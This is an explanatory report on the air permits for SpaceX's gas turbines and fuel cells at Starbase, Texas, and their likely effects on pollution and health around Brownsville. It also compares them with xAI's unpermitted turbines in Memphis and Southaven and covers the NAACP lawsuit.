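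A yearly emissions limit is hard to enforce on its own because a violation may not show up for months. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific*, a 1987 case in Colorado, a federal court held that limits on operating hours or production lowered a plant's potential to emit, but a general promise to stay below a certain tonnage did not. Modern permits often address this with continuous monitors and monthly calculations. The standard permit itself requires records of operating hours but not continuous NOx monitors, so the enforceability of a yearly limit at SpaceX's plant depends heavily on the conditions TCEQ attached to the company's registration.

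SpaceX's cap is only 1.14 tons below the 250-ton threshold, which equals about 22 hours of full operation at the standard permit's limit. That margin is less than 0.5% of the yearly total, but a monitor can be off by several percent and still pass federal accuracy tests, so the turbines could exceed 250 tons without the measurements showing it.

Switching from temporary to permanent turbines could be especially difficult. SpaceX plans to start the new units as it removes the old ones, so both sets could run within the same 12 months. The site would stay below the 250-ton threshold that year only if one cap covered both sets.

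Under federal rules, if SpaceX later asked TCEQ to raise the cap and the increase took the plant past the 250-ton threshold, the turbines would need a full review as though they had not yet been built. SpaceX could then have to add better emission controls to a working plant.

### How common these permits are

In July, Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated quick permits for Texas data centers. Simon (2026) found in *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* that regulators were allowing thousands of new pollution sources to start up without public notice or an environmental review. Each "source" is probably one machine, since a single data center can have dozens of generators. The title's comparison with dry cleaners fits quick permits in general, but the standard permit SpaceX used covers only electricity generators.

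Floodlight's main example is OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, West Texas. According to The Texas Tribune's republished version of the investigation, *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026), the developers have built 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. They want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators, which would make the site one of the largest fossil-fuel power plants in Texas. The site "started out small" on paper, and Floodlight attributes its growth to a permitting loophole.

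Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the Abilene power plant, said nobody told her about the project until well after construction began. Crusoe, the developer, responded that its investments were paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements, which does not answer her complaint about the lack of notice.

Floodlight also used Cleanview's research to count at least 15 gas plants planned for Texas data centers. It found permits for nine of them, which together would allow more than 130 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That total may include plants that went through a full review rather than getting quick permits, and actual emissions are usually lower than permits allow. SpaceX filed its first application two months after the investigation, and its fuel cells alone could add more than a tenth to the total.

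### Adding the turbines and fuel cells together

Each of SpaceX's two plants stays under 250 tons for every pollutant in the published figures. Together they would exceed it for NOx:

| Tons of NOx per year | Turbines | Fuel cells | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the temporary turbines | 248.86 | 57 | 305.86 |
| With the permanent turbines | 244 | 57 | 301 |

Carbon monoxide would almost certainly exceed the threshold too. The fuel cells would emit 245 tons, so the turbines would have to emit less than 5 tons to keep the total under 250. Without a catalyst, the temporary turbines running at 54% of full output would emit roughly 280 to 560 tons, based on EPA's standard emission factors. A catalyst would have to remove more than 98% of those emissions.

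Removing the temporary turbines before the fuel cells start would not bring the total below 250 tons, because the permanent turbines would emit almost as much NOx as the temporary ones. Voltgrid News notes that SpaceX has not disclosed when the fuel cells would start. The total would fall below the threshold only if the fuel cells replaced most of the turbines or SpaceX accepted a lower cap.

### One source or one project

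Federal rules combine activities into one source if they meet three conditions:

- The same company or person controls them.
- They belong to the same broad industry group.
- They are on the same property or on adjacent ones.

SpaceX's two plants seem to meet all three criteria. SpaceX is the applicant for both, and they would share a tract. The rules define industry groups by the first two digits of a standard code. SpaceX used a data-processing code for the turbine site, and electricity generation has a different code. But both plants would generate electricity for SpaceX's own computers, so putting them in different groups would be hard to justify.

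Counting the turbines and fuel cells as one source would not automatically require a full review. When a company adds equipment to a site that is not yet a major source, the addition needs a full review only if it would be a major source by itself. SpaceX projects that the fuel cells would emit less than 250 tons of each pollutant, so it could add them to the turbine site without a full review, even though the combined emissions would exceed the threshold.

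SpaceX could not use this rule if the turbines and fuel cells were really one project. This limit prevents a company from avoiding review by splitting a large plant into small applications. EPA set out its policy on such cases in the Federal Register in 2009 and put it into effect in 2018. Under that policy, a company must combine projects that are "substantially related", either technically or economically. For example, a new burner that cannot work without a new fan belongs in the same project as the fan. Projects are not substantially related just because they were planned at the same time or serve the same general business purpose. If two projects are at least three years apart, EPA presumes they are separate.

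The one-project test would therefore decide the matter if TCEQ treats the turbines as an existing source. There is a good argument that it should not, because TCEQ received the fuel-cell application three days before it approved the turbines, and SpaceX could not legally have started building them without that approval. Opponents could argue that SpaceX is building one new power plant in two stages. On that view, all the emissions would count from the beginning, and opponents would only have to show that the two plants are one source.

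Even if TCEQ approves the fuel cells separately, the combined site would become a major source under the one-source rule once both plants were authorized. After that, a change that added only 40 tons of NOx or 100 tons of carbon monoxide could need a full review, which would make it much harder for SpaceX to keep expanding with small permits. This might even affect the switch to the permanent turbines, although SpaceX could ask to subtract emissions from the units it removed.

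### SpaceX's case for separate permits

SpaceX argues that the turbines and fuel cells are "economically independent" and do not rely on each other, according to 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch. SpaceX has a reasonable case if the two plants would serve separate data centers with different chips, as TechCrunch reported, because it could cancel either plant and still use the other.

SpaceX's case would be much weaker if the plants shared equipment. If the turbines backed up the fuel cells, the two would be technically connected. A shared electrical system or gas line could also count against SpaceX, as could a financing plan that required both plants. The two applications were 66 days apart, which makes a common plan more likely but does not prove that either plant depends on the other.

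Michael Koerber, a former deputy director of EPA's air quality planning office, has criticized "Lego" permitting, in which he said some developers divide a large facility on paper and seek a small permit for each piece to avoid the stricter federal review. His comments appeared in the trade press in September, and 凤凰网 does not report that he was talking about SpaceX. Opponents suspect this practice at Starbase, but his comments are not evidence about how the two plants would operate.

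TCEQ will decide whether to combine them. Texas runs its own federally approved permit program and does not have to apply EPA's 2018 policy exactly as written. TechCrunch asked the agency about the issue but had received no reply when it published its story on 1 December.

Counting the plants together might lead to tighter caps rather than a full review. To keep the combined NOx below 250 tons, SpaceX would have to limit the turbines to about 193 tons. At the standard permit's emission rate, their average output would fall from about 406 MW to 315 MW. SpaceX would also have to reduce carbon monoxide. If the turbines emitted 28 tons of it with a good catalyst, SpaceX would need to cut the fuel cells' carbon monoxide by about 9%, perhaps by installing fewer of them. SpaceX could still generate more than 4 GW without a full review, so emissions might fall without the public getting a hearing.

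### Federal rules are becoming looser

Since 2025 the federal government has made it easier to build power plants for data centers. In September 2025 EPA announced that developers could begin building the non-emitting parts of a project before getting an air permit. At Starbase, this could let SpaceX start on computer buildings while it waits for a permit decision on the fuel cells. But TCEQ might find it harder to refuse a permit after SpaceX has spent a lot of money on the site.

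Martinez (2026) reported in *Proposed rule could limit Texans' voice on pollution permits* that another EPA proposal would give states more power to decide how much notice and public input residents get on permits for sources below the major-source threshold. Texas already approves registrations like SpaceX's without individual notice, so the proposal might change little at Starbase. But it would make it harder to use federal rules to press Texas for more public involvement.

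In July the Trump administration also moved to exempt data-center power plants from acid-rain rules, according to *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* (Stan, 2026). Those rules generally require continuous monitoring of NOx, which would help enforce a tight yearly cap. But they apply mainly to generators that sell electricity, so even without the exemption they might not have covered a plant that SpaceX built only for its own use.

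### Status of the two applications

TCEQ approved the turbine registration on 16 November, after the governor's pause on data center permits had delayed such decisions. Public Citizen criticized the agency for resuming its approvals without telling the public. The permit keeps the 248.86-ton limit from SpaceX's filing.

The fuel-cell application was still pending on 5 December. If TCEQ takes 69 days again, it will decide around 21 January 2027, close to the start of the new governor's term. The Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026) noted that Democrat Gina Hinojosa was weeks from taking office when SpaceX got its turbine permit. The decision could come sooner, because the pause covered part of the earlier wait, or later, if TCEQ asks SpaceX to show that the two plants are independent.

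## Air quality and health around Brownsville

Brownsville has little ozone but some of the worst fine-particle pollution in the United States. SpaceX's plant would add to both. Nobody has published a model of where the exhaust would go, so the amount is unknown.

### Particles and ozone before the plant

Regulators check whether an area meets the federal PM2.5 limit of 9.0 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³) using a "design value", the three-year average of a monitor's yearly averages. Cameron County's preliminary design value for 2022 to 2024 was 14.4 µg/m³, the highest in Texas, according to *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) and Texas Air Quality Update*, a presentation by two TCEQ employees (Mahan and De Arman, 2025).

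The American Lung Association's *Lung Association "State of the Air" 2026 Report* (2026) covers the same three years. It ranks the Brownsville area second worst in the country for year-round particle pollution and fourth worst for daily spikes.

| Pollutant | Federal limit | Cameron County, 2022–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PM2.5, yearly average | 9.0 µg/m³ | 14.4 µg/m³ |
| PM2.5, daily average | 35 µg/m³ | Unhealthy on 23.7 days a year |
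| Ozone, eight-hour average | 70 parts per billion | Unhealthy on 0.3 days a year |

The ozone figure amounts to about one high-ozone day in three years. Nitrogen dioxide is also a smaller concern for now, because every area of Texas meets the federal limits for it. The highest one-hour value in the state was 59 parts per billion, below the limit of 100.

Cameron County's reported particle pollution got much worse within a year. TCEQ's *Texas Preliminary PM2.5 Design Values (DV)* (2024) gave the county a value of 11.0 µg/m³ for 2021 to 2023, and the value for 2022 to 2024 was 14.4. Because the two periods share 2022 and 2023, the particle level in 2024 must have been about 10 µg/m³ higher than in 2021, assuming both values come from the same monitor. The Lung Association's count of unhealthy days rose from 2.3 to 23.7 a year between its last two reports.

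Smoke and dust from far away probably explain only part of the jump in Cameron County's design value. TCEQ (2025) lists days in June and July 2024 when smoke from Mexico and Central America, or dust from the Sahara, reached neighboring Hidalgo County. But Hidalgo's design value rose only from 9.7 to 10.3. The much larger rise in Cameron suggests either a source near the monitor, such as burning or construction, or a faulty instrument.

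### What the monitors miss

TCEQ samples organic vapors on East 6th Street in Brownsville and tests fine particles for metals at Isla Blanca, on South Padre Island. Based on the coordinates in SpaceX's filing, the first site is 8 or 9 miles west-southwest of the planned turbines and the second is about 15 miles northeast. The wind usually comes from the southeast and would carry the exhaust between the two sites, so normal readings there would be weak evidence that the air directly downwind is also normal.

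Amit Raysoni, an air pollution researcher at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the local news site MyRGV that pollution varies within a city, so central monitors "may not accurately capture the exposure of the whole community." He thought the main sources of particles in the area were farm and refuse burning, outdoor grilling, trucks idling at the border bridges, and Saharan dust. He also said the area was by and large "in good shape", which is hard to reconcile with a reading of 14.4 µg/m³, though his comment may predate that reading.

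### The federal decision due in February 2027

Cameron County is still legally classified as meeting federal air standards, so the 250-ton threshold applies to SpaceX. A monitor reading above the limit does not change that classification unless EPA designates the county a "nonattainment" area.

Certified data for 2021 to 2023 put Cameron among 10 Texas counties above the new limit, according to TCEQ. Martinez (2025) reported in *12 Texas counties exceed soot standards only four may face consequences* that Texas nevertheless recommended against designating Cameron and seven other counties. The state blamed either bad monitoring data or "exceptional events" such as wildfires, dust storms and pollution from outside Texas, according to a story that the Brownsville Observer (2025) reposted.

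Excluding exceptional days would probably not lower the average from 14.4 µg/m³ to 9.0. The Lung Association's rate implies about 71 unhealthy days in three years. If TCEQ excluded only those days, they would need to have averaged more than 90 µg/m³ to bring the average down to 9.0. Otherwise, TCEQ would also have to exclude many milder days. Proof that the monitor was faulty could make a bigger difference.

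EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 9.0 soot limit, but the court left it in place on 26 June 2026 (ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026). The next month, another court ordered EPA to name, by 6 February 2027, the areas that violate the limit (Earthjustice's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*).

This date could matter a great deal to SpaceX because the major-source threshold generally falls to 100 tons a year in a nonattainment area for PM2.5. The threshold applies to the particles and to the gases that help form them, including NOx and volatile organic compounds, except any gas that the state shows contributes little to local particle levels. A new major source must match the lowest emission rate that similar plants achieve and secure emission cuts elsewhere in the area.

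The turbines already have their permit, but the fuel cells, which SpaceX projects will emit 188 tons of organic compounds a year, still need approval. If a designation takes effect before TCEQ approves them, they could need this stricter review. If TCEQ took as long as it did with the turbines, it would decide in late January, just before EPA's deadline. Later expansions would be harder to get approved in time.

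### Who lives downwind

Winds around Brownsville come mostly from the southeast, off the Gulf. In winter, cold fronts bring north winds that last a day or more. The distances below are from the coordinates in SpaceX's filing to the center of each town.

| Wind from | Town downwind | Distance | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southeast | Los Fresnos | 10 miles | About 8,000 |
| Southeast | Harlingen | 26 miles | About 70,000 |
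| East-northeast | Brownsville | 9 miles | Nearly 200,000 |
| Northeast | Matamoros, Mexico | 10 miles | More than 500,000 |

The most common wind would therefore carry the exhaust away from the two largest cities. This would lower their average exposure over a year, but a few days of wind from the northeast could still expose most of the people in the area. Some homes on Brownsville's eastern side are also much closer to the plant than the city center is. When TCEQ reviews a plant individually, the applicant reports on a form whether there is a school within 3,000 feet, but SpaceX's standard permit involved no such site review.

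Matamoros has more than twice as many people as Brownsville, but it is easy to overlook because U.S. air standards do not apply in Mexico. A Texas permit review therefore has no federal limit to test there. Smoke also crosses from Mexico into Texas, so the two cities share much of the same air.

About 24% of Brownsville's residents live in poverty, more than double the national rate, the Texas Tribune reported. Poverty can make air pollution more harmful because poorer people are more likely to work outdoors and less likely to see a doctor early. It also makes local asthma rates harder to interpret. Many people in the area have no health insurance, and those who never see a doctor are not diagnosed, so a low rate would not prove that few people have asthma.

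### How NOx becomes ozone and particles

Most NOx leaves a turbine as nitric oxide (NO). Close to the stack, this gas destroys ozone:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

Sunlight then splits the nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) and forms ozone again:

NO₂ + sunlight → NO + O

O + O₂ → O₃

These reactions alone add no ozone overall. But when organic vapors break down in sunlight, they produce compounds that turn NO back into NO₂ without using up ozone, so ozone accumulates.

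Ozone takes hours to form, and wind carries the exhaust away in that time. IQAir's *Air quality in Cameron County* showed winds of 22 to 27 kilometers per hour (about 14 to 17 miles per hour) on a June evening. At that speed, the exhaust would reach Los Fresnos in about 40 minutes and Harlingen in under two hours. Much of the ozone would form even farther inland, so Brownsville could get less ozone from the plant than towns much farther away.

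Fine particles form in a different way. NO₂ reacts with hydroxyl (OH), a short-lived molecule in the air, to make nitric acid. The acid can then combine with ammonia, which comes from farms and from the exhaust treatment on the turbines themselves:

NO₂ + OH → HNO₃

HNO₃ + NH₃ ⇌ NH₄NO₃

The second reaction is reversible. Ammonium nitrate particles form more readily in cool, damp air, and heat turns them back into gas. South Texas is hot for most of the year, so a ton of NOx there probably produces fewer particles than it would in a colder place. Winter nights are the exception, though after a cold front the wind would often carry those particles into Mexico. Near the coast, some of the acid also reacts with sea salt, which tends to produce particles too large to count as PM2.5.

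The turbines would also emit PM2.5 directly. Because these particles don't have to form in the air, their concentration is usually highest within a few miles of the source. For people living near the plant, they could matter more than NOx, the main pollutant in the permit.

### What the health studies can show

Ozone can set off asthma attacks, and particle pollution can cause heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer. The American Lung Association (2026) links both pollutants to early deaths and preterm births. It also warns about data centers that run on fossil fuels, but it has no specific figures for their emissions.

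Estimates of the health risk come mostly from studies of air pollution in general. *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population* (Di et al., 2017) followed about 60 million older Americans and found that death rates were 7.3% higher for every additional 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5, and 1.1% higher for every additional 10 parts per billion of ozone. A study this large can detect small effects, but it cannot rule out that people in dirtier areas differ in some other way that affects their death rates. It also does not separate pollution from gas plants from pollution from other sources.

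A city of 200,000 people might have 1,400 deaths a year. By a rough calculation, if a power plant raised the city's average PM2.5 by 0.1 µg/m³ for many years, the Medicare result would imply about one additional death a year. An increase of 1 µg/m³ would imply about 10. Pollution at the monitor already exceeds the federal limit by 5.4 µg/m³, which would correspond to around 55 deaths a year if the monitor represented the whole city, though that is doubtful.

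Researchers can better judge whether a power plant affects health by comparing the same neighborhoods before and after it closes. *Retirements of Coal and Oil Power Plants in California* (Casey et al., 2018) found that the share of babies born preterm within 5 kilometers of eight plants fell from 7.0% to 5.1% after the plants closed. Other changes in those neighborhoods could have contributed. Results from coal and oil plants should not be applied directly to gas turbines, because coal and oil produce far more sulfur pollution than gas. Henneman and colleagues (2023) estimated that particles from coal plants carried about twice the risk of death of PM2.5 in general.

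The best-known estimate for data centers comes from *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024), which estimated that the electricity and backup generators for US data centers could contribute to about 1,300 early deaths in 2030. The paper combined projected emissions with a simplified model of how pollution spreads, then applied risks from earlier health studies. This method can compare places and policies, but the death toll is a modeled projection that depends on how many data centers companies build and how they power them.

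Measurements near working turbines could test such models. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) linked surges of pollution in Memphis to xAI's data center there, although a rise in pollution does not by itself show that people became ill.

### Other polluters along the ship channel

SpaceX's plant would be one of several new sources of pollution near the port. The largest recently permitted source is a floating power plant, described in Oil & Gas Watch's *Floating gas power plant aboard moored ship in South Texas gets permit* (2026). On 14 July, TCEQ allowed Karpower Valley to install 12 gas engines with a combined capacity of 248 MW on a ship permanently moored in the channel.

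The table compares the permits with SpaceX's figures, in tons per year. The fuel-cell row uses the projections 凤凰网 reported, and the Texas LNG row comes from TCEQ's *Construction Permit Source Analysis & Technical Review*. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Source | NOx | Carbon monoxide | Organic compounds | PM2.5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX turbines | 248.86 | – | – | – | At least 249 |
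| SpaceX fuel cells | 57 | 245 | 188 | – | 490 |
| Texas LNG | 104.9 | 193.2 | 13.2 | 6.35 | 394, including sulfur dioxide |
| Power ship | – | – | – | – | Nearly 754 |
| Rio Grande LNG | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ships and trucks at the port | – | – | – | – | – |

The known figures add up to almost 1,900 tons a year. SpaceX accounts for about 40% of that, even though the figures exclude most of the turbines' emissions. None of these four sources was running when the monitors recorded the 2022 to 2024 readings, so all of their pollution would add to the levels measured then.

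The total leaves out some large sources. Rio Grande LNG is much bigger than Texas LNG and needed a full federal review, which means it could emit at least 250 tons a year of some pollutant. Ships and trucks emit NOx and particles from their diesel engines, but they do not need this kind of permit, so they have no permitted total. A proposed oil refinery at the port could add more. The Trump administration announced the refinery in March (Gonzalez, 2026, *A 'Toxic Tour' of Brownsville's Industrial Future*).

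Emission totals are also a poor measure of harm, since a ton of PM2.5 is generally far more dangerous outdoors than a ton of carbon monoxide. Harm also depends on where the exhaust goes. The LNG sites are several miles northeast of SpaceX's land, so in the usual southeast wind, their exhaust and SpaceX's would mostly travel inland side by side. A wind from the east-northeast could carry both toward Brownsville.

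The power ship has by far the highest emissions per megawatt of capacity. It could emit about 3 tons a year per megawatt, more than 25 times what SpaceX projects for the fuel cells. If the fuel cells perform as SpaceX expects, local air quality would depend much more on the type of generator than on the amount of electricity generated.

### The missing air model

No air model for SpaceX's site had come to light by 5 December, and the company's standard permit did not require one.

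Texas LNG did produce a model, although its plant is also below the 250-ton threshold and would emit less than half as much NOx as the turbines. The company applied for an individual permit and paid $75,000, compared with SpaceX's $900. It published notices in English and Spanish and went through a public meeting and a contested hearing. The hearing led TCEQ to tighten the NOx limit on the plant's heaters from 0.024 to 0.015 pounds per million Btu.

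TCEQ's review of Texas LNG used AERMOD, EPA's standard program for calculating how exhaust spreads in different weather. The review predicted that the terminal would add at most 0.06 µg/m³ to the yearly PM2.5 average, well below the 0.3 µg/m³ that the agency then treated as negligible. That threshold is now 0.13 µg/m³, according to TCEQ (2024).

The same result allows a crude estimate of what the turbines might add. Based on EPA's average emission factors, they could emit about 125 tons of PM2.5 a year at 54% of full output. If each ton had the same effect as at Texas LNG, the maximum increase would be about 1.2 µg/m³, or nine times the negligible level. The real increase should be considerably smaller, because hot turbine exhaust rises and spreads out before it reaches the ground. But even a tenth of 1.2 µg/m³ would be close to the negligible level of 0.13 µg/m³, so without a model there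 is no good basis for assuming that the effect is negligible.

The Texas LNG review also based its estimate of existing PM2.5 levels on a monitor in Corpus Christi, more than 100 miles away, instead of the closest one, a weakness that a new study should avoid. TCEQ considered the choice of monitor reasonable after comparing population and emissions in the two areas. The Corpus Christi average was 9.1 µg/m³, which was acceptable under the old limit of 12 but would exceed today's limit even without the terminal's emissions.

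The consulting firm ALL4 warns that large projects will struggle to pass an air model wherever existing PM2.5 is close to 9.0 µg/m³. Cameron County's PM2.5 level is far above that. A full federal review might therefore have done more than delay SpaceX, since the company would have had to show that its own contribution was too small to matter.

A proper study of the site would need:

- hourly emissions of each pollutant from the turbines and fuel cells, including during startup, and the height and temperature of every stack;
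- several years of local weather data, so that it covers winter fronts and calm nights as well as the usual sea wind;
- readings from monitors in Cameron County, with an explanation for the jump in 2024;
- emissions from the power ship, both LNG terminals and port traffic;
- predicted concentrations at homes and schools, including those in Matamoros.

AERMOD would not be enough to estimate ozone or particles that form hours after emission, which require a regional model that calculates chemical reactions over a much larger area. SpaceX or TCEQ could also put a monitor northwest of the site before the turbines start, because baseline air quality can't be measured once they are running.

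### Noise, water and wildlife

Little is known about the plant's other effects. No noise estimate is available, and the effect of noise on residents would depend heavily on how far the turbines are from the nearest homes. SpaceX has promised Brownsville money for water projects, but the agreement does not show how much water the data center would use.

On 14 November, Bekah Hinojosa, a cofounder of the South Texas Environmental Justice Network, spoke to residents and students on a "toxic tour" of the ship channel. Gonzalez reported that residents worried about toxins, harm to birds and marine life, and strain on the city's infrastructure. These worries were about rockets, gas terminals and other industry as well as AI, so they are not evidence of what this plant would do.

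The closest large refuge area is probably the Bahia Grande, a restored wetland about 5 or 6 miles northeast of SpaceX's site. It belongs to the Laguna Atascosa National Wildlife Refuge and borders the land for the Texas LNG terminal. Hinojosa's group sued over an extension of the terminal's permit, and Higginbotham (2026), in *South Texas Environmental Justice Network v. Texas Commission on Environmental Quality*, ruled against the group for the Fifth Circuit. But the court accepted that people who fish and hike in the refuge had enough at stake to bring the case. Visitors to the Bahia Grande might be able to make a similar argument about pollution from SpaceX's plant, though they would have to show the exhaust was likely to reach them.

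## Comparison with xAI's turbines in Memphis

Before SpaceX applied to put gas turbines at Starbase, xAI, which SpaceX now owns, ran dozens of them around Memphis without air permits. Officials in Tennessee and Mississippi had accepted that turbines on trailers were temporary and did not need permits. A federal judge rejected Mississippi's reasoning on 30 October 2026, and 17 days later Texas approved SpaceX's turbines.

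The Texas turbines have a permit, which limits them to about a fifth of the NOx per megawatt-hour that the Mississippi turbines could emit. But when xAI applied for a permit for a permanent plant in Mississippi, it went through the full federal review that SpaceX avoided in Texas.

### Colossus 1 in Memphis

xAI opened its first large data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024 in a former Electrolux factory in southwest Memphis. The company installed 35 gas turbines there without permits, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). As many as 35 ran for months without pollution controls, Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, reported. An anonymous collection of records on the dispute, *Primary documents*, puts their combined capacity at about 420 MW and the NOx they could emit at 1,000 to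 2,100 tons a year.

The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, treated xAI's turbines as temporary units that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In spring 2025, Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were on and that xAI was storing the rest. But in April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, flew a thermal camera over the site and reported that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. Thermal images can show that a turbine is not idle, but they cannot measure its exhaust or show how many hours it runs.

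On 2 July 2025 the health department approved a permit for 15 turbines. *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (Hardiman, 2025) reports that the department had received more than 1,000 public comments. All 15 are SMT-130s, the model that makes up about half of the temporary fleet planned for Starbase, and the permit requires SCR, the ammonia treatment for NOx, Tri-State Defender reported.

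The Memphis permit allows 87 tons of NOx a year. At the rating in SpaceX's Texas filing, the 15 turbines would have a capacity of about 247 MW, so to run at that capacity all year, they could emit no more than 0.08 pounds per megawatt-hour. Texas allows the same model to emit 0.14 pounds. xAI said the Memphis plant would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country" (WREG). The Memphis limit is low for mobile turbines, though it is close to the 2 ppm that TCEQ has required of another Texas gas plant.

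The permit did not settle whether the earlier turbines had been legal. On 16 July, the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on behalf of the NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green (NAACP, 2025). The center argued that under the county's reasoning, a company could "install and operate any number of new polluting turbines at any time" without approval or controls (Tennessee Lookout, 2025).

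The county's air pollution control board rejected the appeal 6–1 on 15 December, after a seven-hour hearing (Tri-State Defender). xAI said it had already decommissioned all the temporary turbines at the old factory and was running only the ones with permits, according to WREG. By then it was also running a second set of temporary turbines across the state line.

### Colossus 2 and the Southaven plant

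Colossus 2 is in Memphis too, but its main power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. An xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought the land in July 2025. On 25 July, an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the company's turbine plans. The agency replied four days later in a two-paragraph letter. It called the turbines "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within 12 months, according to NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

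The first three turbines arrived on 1 August. That month, the company's consultant told the state to expect 16. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) and later records show how far the fleet outgrew that plan:

| Date | Turbines on site | Capacity | NOx they could emit in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 18 | About 400 MW | – |
| January 2026 | 27 | At least 495 MW | 1,733 tons |
| April 2026 | 33 | – | 2,508 tons |
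| June 2026 | 57 | – | – |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | More than 5,000 tons |

The emission figures come from the NAACP and its lawyers, who assumed that every turbine runs at full output all year, so actual emissions were probably lower. The first two capacity figures are not quite comparable, because the NAACP gave some of the machines lower ratings than the company's consultant did.

Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported the June count from court filings. In mid-July, emails from the state regulator showed 59 turbines, about twice as many as xAI had acknowledged (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Regulators had counted 69 by the end of July, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (2026). No permit listed the turbines,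 so the public relied on aerial photographs, lawsuits and records requests to find out how many there were.

Of the first 33 turbines, only the 14 SMT-130s, the smallest machines on the site, had SCR. Most of the others were TM2500s, another model that SpaceX plans to use in Texas. At Southaven, the TM2500s relied on spraying water into the flame.

According to the NAACP's totals, the six turbines that xAI added in spring 2026, which had no SCR, raised potential NOx emissions by 775 tons, or about 129 tons each. If the earlier turbines without SCR emitted at the same rate, they accounted for about 1,680 of the original 1,733 tons, and the 14 turbines with SCR emitted only about 4 tons each. The 4-ton figure is sensitive to that assumption, but nearly all the potential NOx clearly came from the turbines without SCR.

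### The permanent plant and the removal agreement

While the temporary turbines ran, MZX Tech applied on 22 August 2025 for a permit for a different set. It revised the application in January 2026 and received the permit on 11 March. The permit covers 41 turbines, which the company projected would emit about 425 tons of NOx a year. That is above the 250-ton threshold, so the plant needed a full federal review.

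The Southaven review took 201 days, while SpaceX's Texas registration took 69 and the gas terminal at Port Arthur waited about three years. On the Southaven timetable, a full review of the Starbase turbines would end in late March 2027, about four months after Texas approved them. A full review can therefore delay a project much less than the Port Arthur case suggests, at least where the state supports the project.

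Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) announced the appeal on 9 April. The groups argued that the company had not shown that the plant's pollution would not harm air quality. They also said Mississippi should have required offsets, which are emission cuts at other nearby polluters (NAACP).

On 31 July 2026 the company, whose AI business now uses the name SpaceXAI, said it had agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It expected the removal to take a year (Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). The date is significant because the first turbines would have been on the site for 12 months the next day.

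By 31 August, SpaceXAI had shut off 11 of its temporary turbines in Southaven, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). The NAACP says all of the first 18 turbines had arrived by the end of August 2025. If so, at least seven of them reached the 12-month limit before the company announced it was shutting them off.

The site's demand for power is still growing. In late October, Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

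### The NAACP lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026, with lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from running the turbines without permits and proper controls. They also ask for civil penalties, which can reach $124,426 a day for each violation.

The maximum fine is small compared with the revenue the electricity could support. One violation that lasted a year could cost xAI about $45 million. Cleanview, as Gaffney reports, estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so 495 MW could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $1.2 billion a year. Even then, xAI could have come out ahead financially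 by starting early, so an order to stop the turbines would matter more to it than a fine.

On 15 June the US Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, which asked the court to let the department join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss the case. The department argued that shutting down the power for Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon is also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court in support of dismissal.

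Judge Debra M. Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not dismiss it. She found no plausible reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a citizen's lawsuit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

xAI had its own motion to dismiss. In July it argued that the NAACP was trying to interfere with decisions that Congress had left to government agencies (MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)). It also said that it had relied on Mississippi's letter, and that lawsuits by citizen groups under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional.

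Brown rejected the motion on 30 October. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that the court did not have to follow that position (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She also confirmed that the Act allows the NAACP to sue (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*).

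Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. The ruling does remove xAI's main defense, because the company does not claim to have had permits for the temporary turbines. The state's letter could still help xAI later, since courts consider a company's good faith when they set penalties, along with how much money it made by not complying.

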